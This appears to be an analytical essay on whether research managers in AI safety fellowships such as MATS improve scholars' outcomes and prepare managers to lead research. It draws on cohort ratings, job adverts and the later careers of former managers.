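Comparing the summer 2023 cohort with the following winter's looks more promising, since MATS replaced coaching with research management between the two programmes. Mentors rated scholars' research taste at 7.1 on average in the summer and 7.2 in the winter. Their enthusiasm for scholars continuing in research averaged 8.1 both times.

However, MATS had changed the scale. A scholar who could typically find and pursue good directions independently was described as a 7 in the summer and an 8 in the winter. Mentors who followed the descriptions closely would have given an equally able scholar a higher number in the winter, so ability could have declined slightly even though ratings rose by 0.1. But many mentors probably just gave whatever number felt right. The winter ratings were also collected halfway through the program, when scholars had worked with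 their managers for only about five weeks.

The scholars' own ratings don't help, because the summer and winter surveys asked different questions and the answers to one can't be converted into answers to the other. In the summer, MATS asked scholars only at the end how much the programme had improved their ability to iterate on a research direction. The average rating was 6.9 out of 10. In the winter, it asked them before and after the programme how good they were at this.

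Later cohorts have supplied more data but not the missing comparison. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives these averages for mentors' ratings:

| Cohort | Scholars rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

All four cohorts had research managers. Mentors' ratings combine technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, with no separate score for taste. The average ratings are fairly flat across cohorts. Scholars may not have changed much, or every cohort may have improved while mentors raised their standards to match, judging each scholar against others they had recently met.

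Publications are also hard to compare because recent alumni have had less time to publish. By the May 2026 analysis, 94% of those whose last phase was the extension after summer 2024 had published, compared with 14% of the winter 2026 cohort. The 2025 alumni survey includes ten people from summer 2023, the last cohort without managers. Seven had published, and three had a paper at a top conference. Ten respondents from winter 2024–25 who hadn't done an extension had the same totals, despite having had less time. That slightly favours the later cohort, but in groups of ten, one more person publishing would raise the publication rate by ten percentage points.

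Even if recent scholars turn out to lead much more often than earlier ones, there would be several possible explanations. MATS has become much harder to get into. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports 878 applicants for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026, when MATS made about 120 offers. That is an admission rate of roughly 5%, a third of the rate in winter 2023–24. Scholars now also have more mentors, longer programmes and funded extensions of up to a year.

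The job market has changed in the other direction. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers in the field grew only 1.25-fold. An able scholar might therefore wait longer for a job with any responsibility, or start an organisation because nobody has hired them. Starting an organisation for that reason would count as leadership in MATS's figures, but it would be odd to credit a research manager with it.

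AI tools make the comparison even harder. A scholar can now hand much of the coding to an agent and quickly finish experiments that would have taken the 2023 cohort weeks, so more papers don't necessarily mean better research taste. Working with agents might give scholars more practice at deciding what to test next, but it won't teach them to resolve disputes between collaborators, such as when two people both expect to be first author.

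MATS has also started recruiting people who want to lead. In autumn 2026, it added a track for founders and field-builders. If the share of alumni who found organisations rises in a few years, this track will be the first explanation to check.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but founding an organisation is too rare to be a useful outcome to measure. If 10% of scholars without a research manager became founders, and 15% of those with one, a trial would need about 1,400 scholars for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many as have ever taken part in MATS.

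The research plans that scholars write during the programme would give quicker results, but they predict later outcomes poorly. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between plan grades and mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 in winter 2024–25 to 0.06 in winter 2026, and the correlation with later publications was close to zero throughout. A trial that delayed research management for half the scholars could show whether managers improve plans, but better plans would give little reason to expect more research leads.

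The test of research taste that MATS has used in its application process might work better. MATS could give it again at the end of the programme, with graders who don't know when each answer was written or how much support the scholar had. Two or three years later, it could ask the same scholars who chose their current research question, who can decide to drop it, and how many people report to them. MATS doesn't seem to have asked these questions in any of its alumni surveys.

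## The argument that managing research prepares someone to lead it

Someone who spends months helping with other people's research projects might learn how to lead one. A researcher argued this on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, having recently managed six groups in MARS, a part-time fellowship that starts with a week in Cambridge and continues remotely. The post was for people who have done some AI safety research but don't yet have a full-time job. The researcher proposed that they work as research managers on a fixed-term contract of about three months, then go back to research.

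### Three months with five research groups

The MARS manager compares spending the three months as a fellowship scholar working on a single project with spending them managing five research groups, each with one mentor and three or four scholars.

The manager of the five groups has to set priorities, divide up work, maintain morale, arrange schedules and help get results published, just as anyone running their own group does. The manager also sees how five mentors supervise and what goes wrong in their teams. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and the MARS manager thinks people can only get it by taking part in many projects. A scholar would need more than a year to take part in five projects.

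By the end, the manager knows five mentors who work at AI safety organisations and 15 to 20 scholars, some of whom will soon join other such organisations. Any of them could provide an introduction, and the mentors could write references. The manager might also be able to say on their CV that they managed five teams, which together produced three papers accepted at ICML. The MARS manager expects this to help with applications for team lead jobs and for grants to start a research group, and to help somewhat even with applications for ordinary research jobs.

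The MARS manager admits that the comparison is one-sided and partly strawmans the choice of joining a fellowship as a scholar. It was meant to point out advantages that people overlook, and it leaves out internships and independent research. A contract manager makes no progress on their own research agenda, may lose momentum on existing projects, and may find other people's problems draining, whereas a scholar might be hired by their mentor. The MARS manager also thinks that anyone without a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference should probably get one first.

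The argument is much more plausible for people who already have research experience. Someone with three good papers and no experience of managing people would learn more from a management contract than from writing a fourth paper. Someone with no papers would probably learn more from writing one.

When the MARS manager wrote the post, they had not yet tested the whole plan. They were a researcher on another fellowship, PIBBSS, and were considering moving into research management permanently. They could describe managing six groups, but could not say whether it had made them a better research lead.

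Short contracts do exist. In 2024, Pivotal Research advertised for managers to work until March 2025, at 70–100% of full-time hours, with the option of an extension. But a programme has good reason to prefer managers who stay, because otherwise it has to recruit and train new ones for every cohort, so a contract manager who leaves after three months does little to relieve the shortage of managers.

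### What a research lead has to do

In April 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety institute, advertised for someone to develop a research agenda and to build and lead a team. According to *Research Lead* (2026), this person would mentor the technical staff but still write code and run experiments. They could also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers. FAR.AI would judge them mainly on whether AI companies and governments changed what they did, and less on publications. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar posts. In Tech Nation's *Research Director*, it wants someone who can set a technical team's vision and ensure that its work is rigorous.

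Few people are good at everything that leading a team involves. Kuhn, in *Categories of leadership on technical teams*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic, divides the work into overall direction, people management, project management and technical leadership. A research manager in a fellowship gets very different amounts of practice at these:

| What a research lead does | How far a research manager practises it | What the practice consists of |
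|---|---|---|
| Plans projects and removes obstacles | Fully | Weekly goals, deadlines, problems with computing |
| Coaches people and handles conflict | Fully | Weekly meetings, disputes between collaborators |
| Divides work within a team | Partly | More with groups than with scholars working alone |
| Judges technical work | Partly | Comments on experiments and drafts, while the mentor has the main say |
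| Chooses the direction | Hardly at all | Questions about a plan that the scholar and mentor decide on |
| Hires people | Hardly at all | Help with selection in some programmes |
| Controls a budget | Hardly at all | Requests for more computing money |
| Has formal authority | Hardly at all | None over scholars; senior managers lead other managers |
| Answers for the results | Hardly at all | Responsibility for the support, not the findings |

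The MARS manager is right about priorities, morale and schedules. But Kuhn says project management is one of the easiest parts of leadership to delegate. Anthropic's inference team, which runs the company's models for users, split into small groups when it grew past ten people, and the leads of those groups managed their own projects. So a contract manager gets the most practice at work that a busy research lead is likely to delegate.

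Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, divided its leadership in a similar way. Chris Olah set the direction and led the technical work, while Shan Carter managed the people and projects. Kuhn explains that setting the direction depended heavily on intuitive judgements by someone who knew the research in depth. One of these was to bet on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, and that bet led to several major results. A few months of research management would be useful preparation for Carter's job, but not for Olah's.

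The same skills could lead to other senior posts. In *Head of Engineering Research*, FAR.AI describes a job that is 90% building and managing a technical team, with plans to grow it from 15 people to 30. This is much closer to what research managers practise, but FAR.AI wants an experienced technical leader, and a three-month contract doesn't provide enough experience for that.

Some management jobs also involve more say over the research. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has advertised a research manager job in which someone with a strong research background could advise on research direction and help set up new areas of research. A researcher in that job would get at least some practice in choosing a direction.

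### What a manager can learn by watching

The most interesting part of the proposal is that a research manager sees five groups up close. Watching five mentors choose experiments could teach the manager a lot about research, even if they never choose one themselves.

How closely a manager sees the research depends on how much time they have. If 20 scholars each take an hour and a half a week, as Holmes estimates for MATS, they take up 30 hours of the manager's week, or six hours per group. The manager would spend most of that time hearing about the work or reading drafts, and might never see the mentor discard several bad ideas before suggesting a good one.

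Kidd told Haimes that researchers develop research taste mainly by repeatedly forming a hypothesis, testing it and finding out whether they were right. By this standard, a scholar with one project may get more useful practice than a manager with five, because the scholar has to commit to a hypothesis and spend a few weeks working on it.

A manager could get some of this practice by making predictions. Before the scholar in the running example sees an experiment's results, the manager writes down what they expect and whether they would have run that experiment at all. With five groups, they could do this dozens of times in three months. Kuhn considers the ability to predict what a project will achieve the most important skill for setting a team's direction, and this would be a quick way to practice it. The MARS manager doesn't suggest anything like this, and a manager who just listens to five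 groups' weekly updates will probably learn much less.

The contacts would also help more with getting a management job than one that involves setting a research agenda. Recommendations carry a lot of weight in AI safety hiring, and five mentors can say that a contract manager was organised, perceptive and good with anxious scholars, but they will have seen little of the manager's own research.

### Amplifiers

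MATS calls people who are good at this kind of work amplifiers. The term comes from yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, who interviewed 31 senior people in the field in early 2024. They sorted researchers into three loose types:

- Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments.
- Iterators make progress within existing directions by running many experiments and learning quickly from the results.
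- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are at their best managing people and projects, or communicating.

Amplifiers can be leaders, but yams and colleagues picture them running field-building work or serving as "lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste". Kidd compares amplifiers to technical program managers, who coordinate engineering teams and understand the code without having to write much of it. Filan, Heninger and Griffin use the same term for research managers in their joint account for MATS.

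Kidd clearly distinguishes amplifiers from the research leads that MATS mainly hopes to produce. This is awkward for the MARS manager's proposal, because it suggests that managing research prepares people for a different kind of leadership. Some employers seem to agree. Several of the people yams and colleagues interviewed wanted an amplifier who also had strong research vision, but they had noticed that people with vision and taste tended to be worse at things like compromise. Because their existing leaders could provide the vision, they looked mainly for people who worked well with others. A researcher who becomes known as an excellent manager might therefore get a senior job in which someone else chooses the research.

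Kidd has also given probably the best argument for the proposal. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that fast-growing teams need people who can quickly take on management and become research leads. One person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. Organisations find it very hard to hire good people managers who also have enough research experience, which Kidd likened to trying to hit two bullseyes. A researcher with several papers already has the research experience, and a management contract might help them learn to manage people.

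Kidd predicted in the same interview that amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two, because AI was taking over more of the technical work. 80,000 Hours similarly expects the field to rely more on managers who can coordinate teams of people and AI systems. But it was arguing for hiring mid-career professionals, who have much more experience than a three-month contract provides. yams and colleagues thought that amplifiers develop mainly through ordinary work experience, often outside AI safety, and gain responsibility as they improve.

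Kidd told Haimes that the field had no good training process for amplifiers. MATS has since added a *Founding & Field-Building* track, which may help. One of its streams covers research amplification, including the operational work needed to expand an alignment research team. Scholars on the track spend 12 weeks building something new, with weekly advice from people who have done it before. One mentor expects them to spend the first week or two working out what to build. This work is much closer to running an organisation than managing five groups whose mentors have already chosen the questions.

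### A career of its own

The London manager, who wrote about the job in 2026 after six months at MATS, would probably question taking it in order to lead research later. They don't enjoy doing research, and they prefer learning about many research areas to going deep into one. They think the job suits people who mainly want to help others.

They also consider research management a good medium- or long-term career in itself, with plenty of skills to keep improving and a close view of interesting research. The London manager partly rejects the question of what the job prepares people for. They think AI is changing work so quickly that there is little point in planning a career several years ahead.

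A short contract could still make sense. If planning is so hard, three months is a fairly small commitment for testing the job, and someone who took it to become a research lead might find that they preferred managing. The MARS manager would welcome that, and hoped the post would lead some researchers to change careers permanently. But someone who cares mainly about their own agenda may do the job badly. Scholars need a manager who will listen carefully even to the fifth account of a failed experiment that week, and won't quietly steer the project towards their own interests.

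Employers look for different kinds of people. Maite's *CBAI is hiring Research Managers* describes a fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that is looking for people moving into AI safety from research coordination, teaching or programme management. MATS welcomes people like these but also invites AI safety professionals who want to develop their management skills, which fits the MARS manager's proposal better. The longer-term prospects MATS describes are leading a team of research managers or a major project within MATS, rather than a research team. People also move from leading research to managing it. One manager in MATS's London office previously led research as chief science officer at Leap Laboratories.

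People who only want to find out whether they like managing research can try it part-time. The London manager particularly recommends mentoring in Algoverse's research programme, which trains its mentors and has other staff to provide technical expertise. The mentors manage people and projects and comment on research ideas. A researcher could do this alongside their own project and avoid much of the loss of momentum that the MARS manager warns about.

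### Mentoring as preparation

Someone who wants to lead research could instead spend the three months mentoring. A mentor usually chooses or approves the question, judges the results, and risks their own reputation if the paper is wrong. These are the parts of leadership that a research manager practises least. MATS mentors also choose their scholars, but MATS pays the scholars and handles most of the administration, so mentoring teaches little about budgets or employing people.

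MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors how much better they were at mentoring than they would have been without the programme. Rocket and colleagues report an average answer of 18%. Filan's figure for scholars' productivity is also 18%, but it measures something else. It is hard to say what being 18% better at mentoring means, and mentors had to guess how they would have developed otherwise. Sixteen of them were new to MATS, so many may have had a lot to learn.

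One mentor gave a more concrete answer. They planned to take two or three interns the next summer at CHAI, an AI safety research centre, and thought that without MATS they might have had the confidence for only one or two. They estimated that the programme had brought their development as a mentor forward by three to six months, and they considered this experience more important overall than the research their scholars had produced. This is one person's guess, but it is about supervising more people, which is much closer to leadership than a general feeling of having improved. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate from research managers.

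Most people without a full-time research job couldn't become MATS mentors, but they may be able to mentor elsewhere. Kidd told Haimes that many MATS scholars had mentored at AI Safety Camp during the programme or just after the extension, and others at SPAR, which also asks for less of a mentor's time. The MARS manager doesn't consider this option, though it seems better preparation for a research lead than either of the two options they compare. Someone leading one small project would meet fewer people than a manager with five groups, but would have to choose a question, explain it to others and decide what to do when the first results were disappointing.

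However, research managers might make mentoring less useful as preparation for leadership. Kidd says MATS tries to keep managing people somewhat separate from supervising research. This suits a mentor who already knows how to manage people, but a new mentor may need the practice. Kuhn observes that when companies put their strongest technical person in charge of a team, the part of the job that person most often does badly is people management.

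The loss is probably small on average. Research managers saved the median mentor only about four hours that winter, and mentors still reported becoming better at mentoring. But a new mentor can learn more from a few difficult conversations than from many routine ones, and a manager is most likely to take over the difficult ones.

If scholars quarrel over first authorship, for example, the research manager could talk to them and tell the mentor once they had agreed. Or the manager could help the mentor prepare for the conversation, sit in on it and discuss it afterwards. The second approach would take an hour or two of the mentor's time, but the mentor would have handled the conflict personally.

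How much this matters depends on where the mentor goes next. On a large team, they may be able to work alongside a people manager, as Olah did. But yams and colleagues found that organisations with fewer than ten staff seldom need to hire amplifiers, partly because their founders usually have the people skills already. A mentor who starts a small research organisation will therefore have to handle arguments about authorship without a research manager.

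## What former research managers did next

Public profiles show where six former research managers from MATS, ERA and Pivotal went next. None clearly leads a research team. Three took senior posts at MATS, two manage research elsewhere, and one went to do research.

| Manager | Background | Managed research at | Later post | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cory | Ten years at Uber, building and leading science and research teams | MATS | Chief of staff, MATS | Leading a programme or organisation |
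| Nate Delaney-Busch | Doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, then data science at start-ups | MATS | Interim scientific director, MATS | Leading a programme or organisation |
| Keivan Navaie | Professor of AI, adviser to a regulator | MATS (senior) | Head of the MATS Residency | Leading a programme or organisation |
| Cameron Holmes | Ten years in product management | MATS (senior) | Research manager, UK AI Security Institute | Managing research elsewhere |
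| Morgan Simpson | Summer research fellowships in AI governance and existential risk | ERA, then Pivotal (senior) | Research program manager, Constellation Institute | Managing research elsewhere |
| Daniel Filan | Doctoral research in AI | MATS (senior) | Technical staff, METR | Doing research |

Nobody in the table left for work outside the field, but people who did would be the hardest to find. MATS's staff page mentions the earlier posts of people who stayed, but doesn't list people who have left.

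It is unclear what two other former managers did next. Avery Griffin went from AI Safety Camp to a research grant, then became a MATS scholar and later a manager. MATS's *Join our team* dates the manager job to 2024–25 and quotes Griffin on having learned far more than expected. Jonathan Michala was a senior research manager in July 2026, according to MATS's *Jonathan Michala*, but was no longer on the staff page in November. Jeffrey Heninger is still at MATS.

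The numbers are small partly because the job is new. MATS introduced research managers in late 2023, so even the first of them have had only about three years to move on. Someone who managed research in 2025 and goes on to lead a research team in 2030 would support the MARS manager's argument, but can't be counted yet.

### What they brought with them

Most of the six could have been candidates for their later jobs without having managed any scholars. Cory had led research teams at Uber for longer than MATS has existed. Navaie is a professor at Lancaster University and had been principal technology adviser to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. He now runs the Residency for experienced researchers, so he is responsible for a programme but not a research agenda.

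Delaney-Busch is harder to classify. A scientific director might have some say in which research MATS supports, which would be closer to research leadership than anything a research manager does. But mentors still direct the projects, and his post is interim. He had also driven research programmes before, at start-ups working on rare epilepsies and pregnancy complications. His promotion and Navaie's are both recent. In May 2026, MATS's *Nate Delaney-Busch* and *Keivan Navaie* still gave their old titles.

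Filan's move is the most surprising, because Filan had finished a doctorate at Berkeley, decided against a research career and become a research manager to stay around researchers. METR's *Daniel Filan* lists a later job in risk assessment at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Perhaps managing other people's research made doing research more attractive again. The doctorate probably mattered more to METR than the management experience did, and Filan's long-running podcast of interviews with researchers about catastrophic risks from AI may also have mattered more. Filan didn't stay long. By June 2026, METR listed Filan as former staff, and the next post is unknown.

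The job seems to have mattered more for Holmes, a former product director in financial services who already knew how to manage people but had little to show an employer in AI safety. In *Cameron Holmes*, Holmes describes managing interpretability research at MATS and helping the London team grow. After roughly a year of this work, Holmes could offer the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) management experience and a working knowledge of alignment research. MATS probably helped Holmes change fields, which is valuable but different from turning a manager into a research lead.

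Simpson, the only former ERA manager in the table, is the clearest case of someone advancing through research management itself. He was a research manager at ERA and a senior research manager at Pivotal. According to Constellation Institute, a non-profit with a research centre in Berkeley, he now leads the design and delivery of research management across the fellowships it supports. Someone without his earlier experience would be unlikely to get that job. He has also co-authored papers with an AI governance group at Oxford, so he hasn't given up research entirely.

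Managers' earlier careers will make it hard to judge MATS's contribution in future cases too. Patryk Wielopolski, a current MATS manager in London, spent six years building a software company's AI research agenda and leading its research engineers. If he leads an AI safety team in 2028, that experience will be the obvious explanation. If someone like the former baseball analyst or the former actuary ends up setting a research agenda, MATS will have a much better claim to some of the credit.

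### People who may have held the job

In its retrospectives on the 2023–24 programmes, MATS thanks many staff by name but rarely gives their titles. Several of them have well-documented later careers, but it isn't documented whether they were ever research managers.

Henry Sleight is the most important of them. He led MATS's London programme, which then had about 30 people, and worked closely with MATS mentors at Anthropic. He may well be the London coordinator who first tried research management with Ethan Perez's scholars. He was also a research fellow under Perez in Constellation's Astra Fellowship. By August 2025 he was managing the Anthropic Fellows Program at Constellation. In *Hi, I'm Henry!*, he describes supervising more than 15 projects there at once, on subjects from interpretability to the welfare of AI models. He had studied Classics at Oxford and co-founded a project on global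 challenges, so a technical degree doesn't explain his success.

That month Sleight was also recruiting research program managers for his own team. In *Hiring*, he told applicants that the role had "helped me break into AI safety research". He was trying to fill vacancies when he wrote that, but he had contributed to papers. Of the people in the table, he comes closest to what the MARS manager promised. But the people he was hiring would run research programmes "in collaboration with top AI safety researchers", and nothing suggests that he chose the programme's research agenda. Constellation now lists him under special projects.

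Rocket Drew, the main author of MATS's winter retrospective, now reports on AI for the technology news site The Information, according to its page *Rocket Drew*. Matthew Wearden, whom MATS thanks in its retrospective on the 2024 extension, joined the organisation as its second UK employee and is now its interim head of growth. Laura Vaughan leads what MATS calls its Research team, which supports the scholars' research and has no agenda of its own. Aris Richardson worked on programmes at MATS and now manages research programmes at Constellation.

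It is also uncertain whether Tilman Räuker, Pivotal's co-director, was a research manager. His forum profile lists ERA's guide to managing early-career researchers among his posts, so he clearly knew the job well, but it doesn't show that he held it. Shujaat Mirza probably was a research manager, having written of supporting MATS scholars "as an Amplifier", the word MATS uses for its research managers. Mirza's next job is unknown, as is that of McKenna Fitzgerald, who helped edit the winter retrospective.

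Counting all of these people as former research managers would add several to the group leading a programme or organisation and make Drew the first to have left for other work. The number leading a research team would still be zero.

### Promotion at MATS

For managers who stay, the usual next step is to manage other managers. MATS rarely hires anyone straight into a senior post, according to its October 2026 advertisement, *Research Manager*. But in December 2025 it advertised for people to lead teams of three or four managers, asking for at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry. The Berkeley salary was $160,000 to $200,000, compared with $130,000 to $180,000 for ordinary research managers a year later.

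The requirement of three years' management experience is hard to meet for someone whose only relevant job has been research management, because scholars don't report to their research managers. MATS seems to be more flexible with its own staff. In June 2026, MATS's *Jeffrey Heninger* listed him as a senior research manager, though his published background includes no staff management, only research in plasma physics and the history of technology, and undergraduate teaching. Michala's background was a mathematics doctorate and student groups. By contrast, MATS's *Perusha Moodley* describes a long career in software before MATS, and the former diplomat, also a senior manager, had run international teams.

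Heninger and Michala are therefore the best evidence that research management prepares people to lead anyone at all. Neither had an obvious earlier career in management that would explain the promotion. But both had research training, and MATS was growing so fast that it needed many senior managers quickly. A slower-growing organisation might have promoted them later.

The senior job fills some of the gaps in a research manager's experience. MATS expects senior managers to develop the people under them, help with hiring and performance management, and take responsibility for their sub-team's results, such as whether scholars reach their milestones and what mentors think of the support. Like a team lead, a senior manager may have to give a colleague bad news about their work, such as that the scholars they support are unhappy. But the scholars' mentors still decide on the research.

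Promotion also takes people further from the research. After becoming a senior manager, Holmes had half as many scholars and instead met weekly with other managers, helped with difficult cases they couldn't settle alone, and hired and trained new managers. Holmes also contributed to grant applications and wrote strategy memos. Holmes found the internal projects less directly rewarding than working with scholars and felt conflicted about the change, but thought some of the projects might do more good. *About my Job* describes leaving MATS as one of the toughest choices its author has made.

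A research manager who wants to run an organisation would learn a lot from the promotion, but one who wants to set a research agenda might do better to turn it down, or at least to keep working with enough scholars to still hear about experiments every week.

### Research manager posts elsewhere

The job Holmes moved to shares its title with the one at MATS, but it may carry much more authority. Other organisations use the title for a job with less. These posts are all possible next steps for a former manager:

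| Post | Manages staff | Say over research direction |
|---|---|---|
| Senior research manager, MATS | Yes, up to four research managers | Advice only |
| Research manager, AISI's Alignment team | Yes, the researchers themselves | Shared with the team and its research lead |
| Research program manager, Constellation | Varies | Helps to design programmes |
| Research manager, Center on Long-Term Risk | No | Advice only |
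| Research manager, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | None mentioned | None mentioned |

AISI's 2025 advertisement, *Research Manager – Alignment*, describes someone who manages theorists and machine learning scientists, gives them regular feedback, and recruits more of them, often by approaching leading experts directly. The team has a lot of freedom to choose its work. It also recommends outside projects for funding and supervises that research. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, led the research at the time.

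Of these posts, this one is the closest to leading a research team. Suppose, as in the running example, one of AISI's researchers wanted to run the experiment on ten more models and the manager thought it was a waste of time. A MATS manager could only argue, whereas a line manager could treat it as a decision about how the researcher spends the next quarter, but would probably need Irving's agreement if the disagreement was about science. The division resembles the one between Carter and Olah at Anthropic, where one is responsible for the people and the other for the direction.

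It is unclear whether Holmes has all of these duties. The advertisement closed in June 2025, while Holmes was still at MATS, and Holmes's profile gives only the title and the team. If Holmes manages the researchers and has a real say in what they work on, the number of former managers leading a research team should arguably be one instead of zero.

AISI also wanted more experience than most research managers have. Its list of desirable experience included managing strong research or engineering teams, hands-on work with language models, and several highly rated papers at top conferences. Candidates needed only some of these, but a research manager would gain few of them from a year or two of weekly meetings with scholars.

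The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing suffering on an enormous scale, offers a role at the other extreme. In 2026 it advertised for someone to support its research affiliates, who work on conceptual questions without a line manager. CLR's *Open Position* describes the manager as a "thinking partner" who doesn't line-manage the researchers or set the research direction. The job typically takes 10 to 20 hours a week, pays £44 an hour and guarantees no minimum hours. CLR promises not to ask the manager for any opinion of a researcher that the manager wouldn't give the researcher directly. This neatly solves the conflict that MATS managers face when they report to mentors.

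CLR would judge the manager largely by asking affiliates how useful the support was. Its managing director would also consider whether the manager was steering affiliates in a productive direction. This is slightly odd, because the manager isn't supposed to choose their direction, but a good manager could presumably guide them by asking the right questions. The job would add little to what someone had already learned at MATS, apart from more practice with researchers who have no mentor.

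The jobs at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative are also much like the MATS job. Maite, its director of operations, advertised for one full-time and one part-time manager to support fellows and their mentors, who come from AI companies and universities such as Harvard and MIT. The part-time job could become full-time for an exceptional candidate. These jobs are good ways into research management, but less obviously a step up for someone who has already done it.

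Constellation offers more room to grow. Its research programmes team supports the Astra Fellowship and the fellowships of Anthropic and OpenAI. Peter Wallich, who co-leads the team, builds new programmes and manages research for individual fellows, according to MIT's *Peter Wallich*. Designing a programme involves decisions a MATS manager seldom makes, such as what sort of researchers to admit and how much structure to give them. These decisions affect many projects at once, but only indirectly.

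People move between these employers in both directions. Wallich worked at AISI, part of the British government, before he joined Constellation. Will, who now manages the MATS extension in London, used to run the grant pipeline for AISI's alignment research programme. One of MATS's current research managers was previously a project research manager at AI Safety Camp. Experience of supporting researchers seems to transfer easily between organisations, which makes a long career in research management more plausible than it was in 2023.

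### From research manager to research lead

Lisa Thiergart went from research manager to research lead during two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is not a fellowship. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, in its profile *Lisa Thiergart*, credits her with founding and leading MIRI's technical governance team. The team studied the limits of AI model tests and how countries could verify international agreements on AI. It also advised governments on regulation.

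Her earlier career explains some of this. She had specialised in machine learning research, including reinforcement learning for robotics, and had been a MATS scholar. The timing also helped. In the comments on Rocket and colleagues' 2024 retrospective, one reader mentions that MIRI was shifting towards technical governance, and a reply from MATS describes this as a new focus that Thiergart and another alum were exploring. An institute building a new team may well choose a manager who has research training and already knows its researchers.

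A fellowship rarely gives a research manager an opening to lead research. The research agendas belong to the mentors, most of whom work for other organisations, and when a promising new direction appears, a scholar or mentor usually takes it up. A MATS manager who notices a gap between six projects has nobody to assign to it. The research manager role at MIRI may also have been different, with more involvement in the research from the start. For a manager who eventually wants to lead research, a job inside a research organisation seems the better choice, even if the title and the weekly meetings are much the same.
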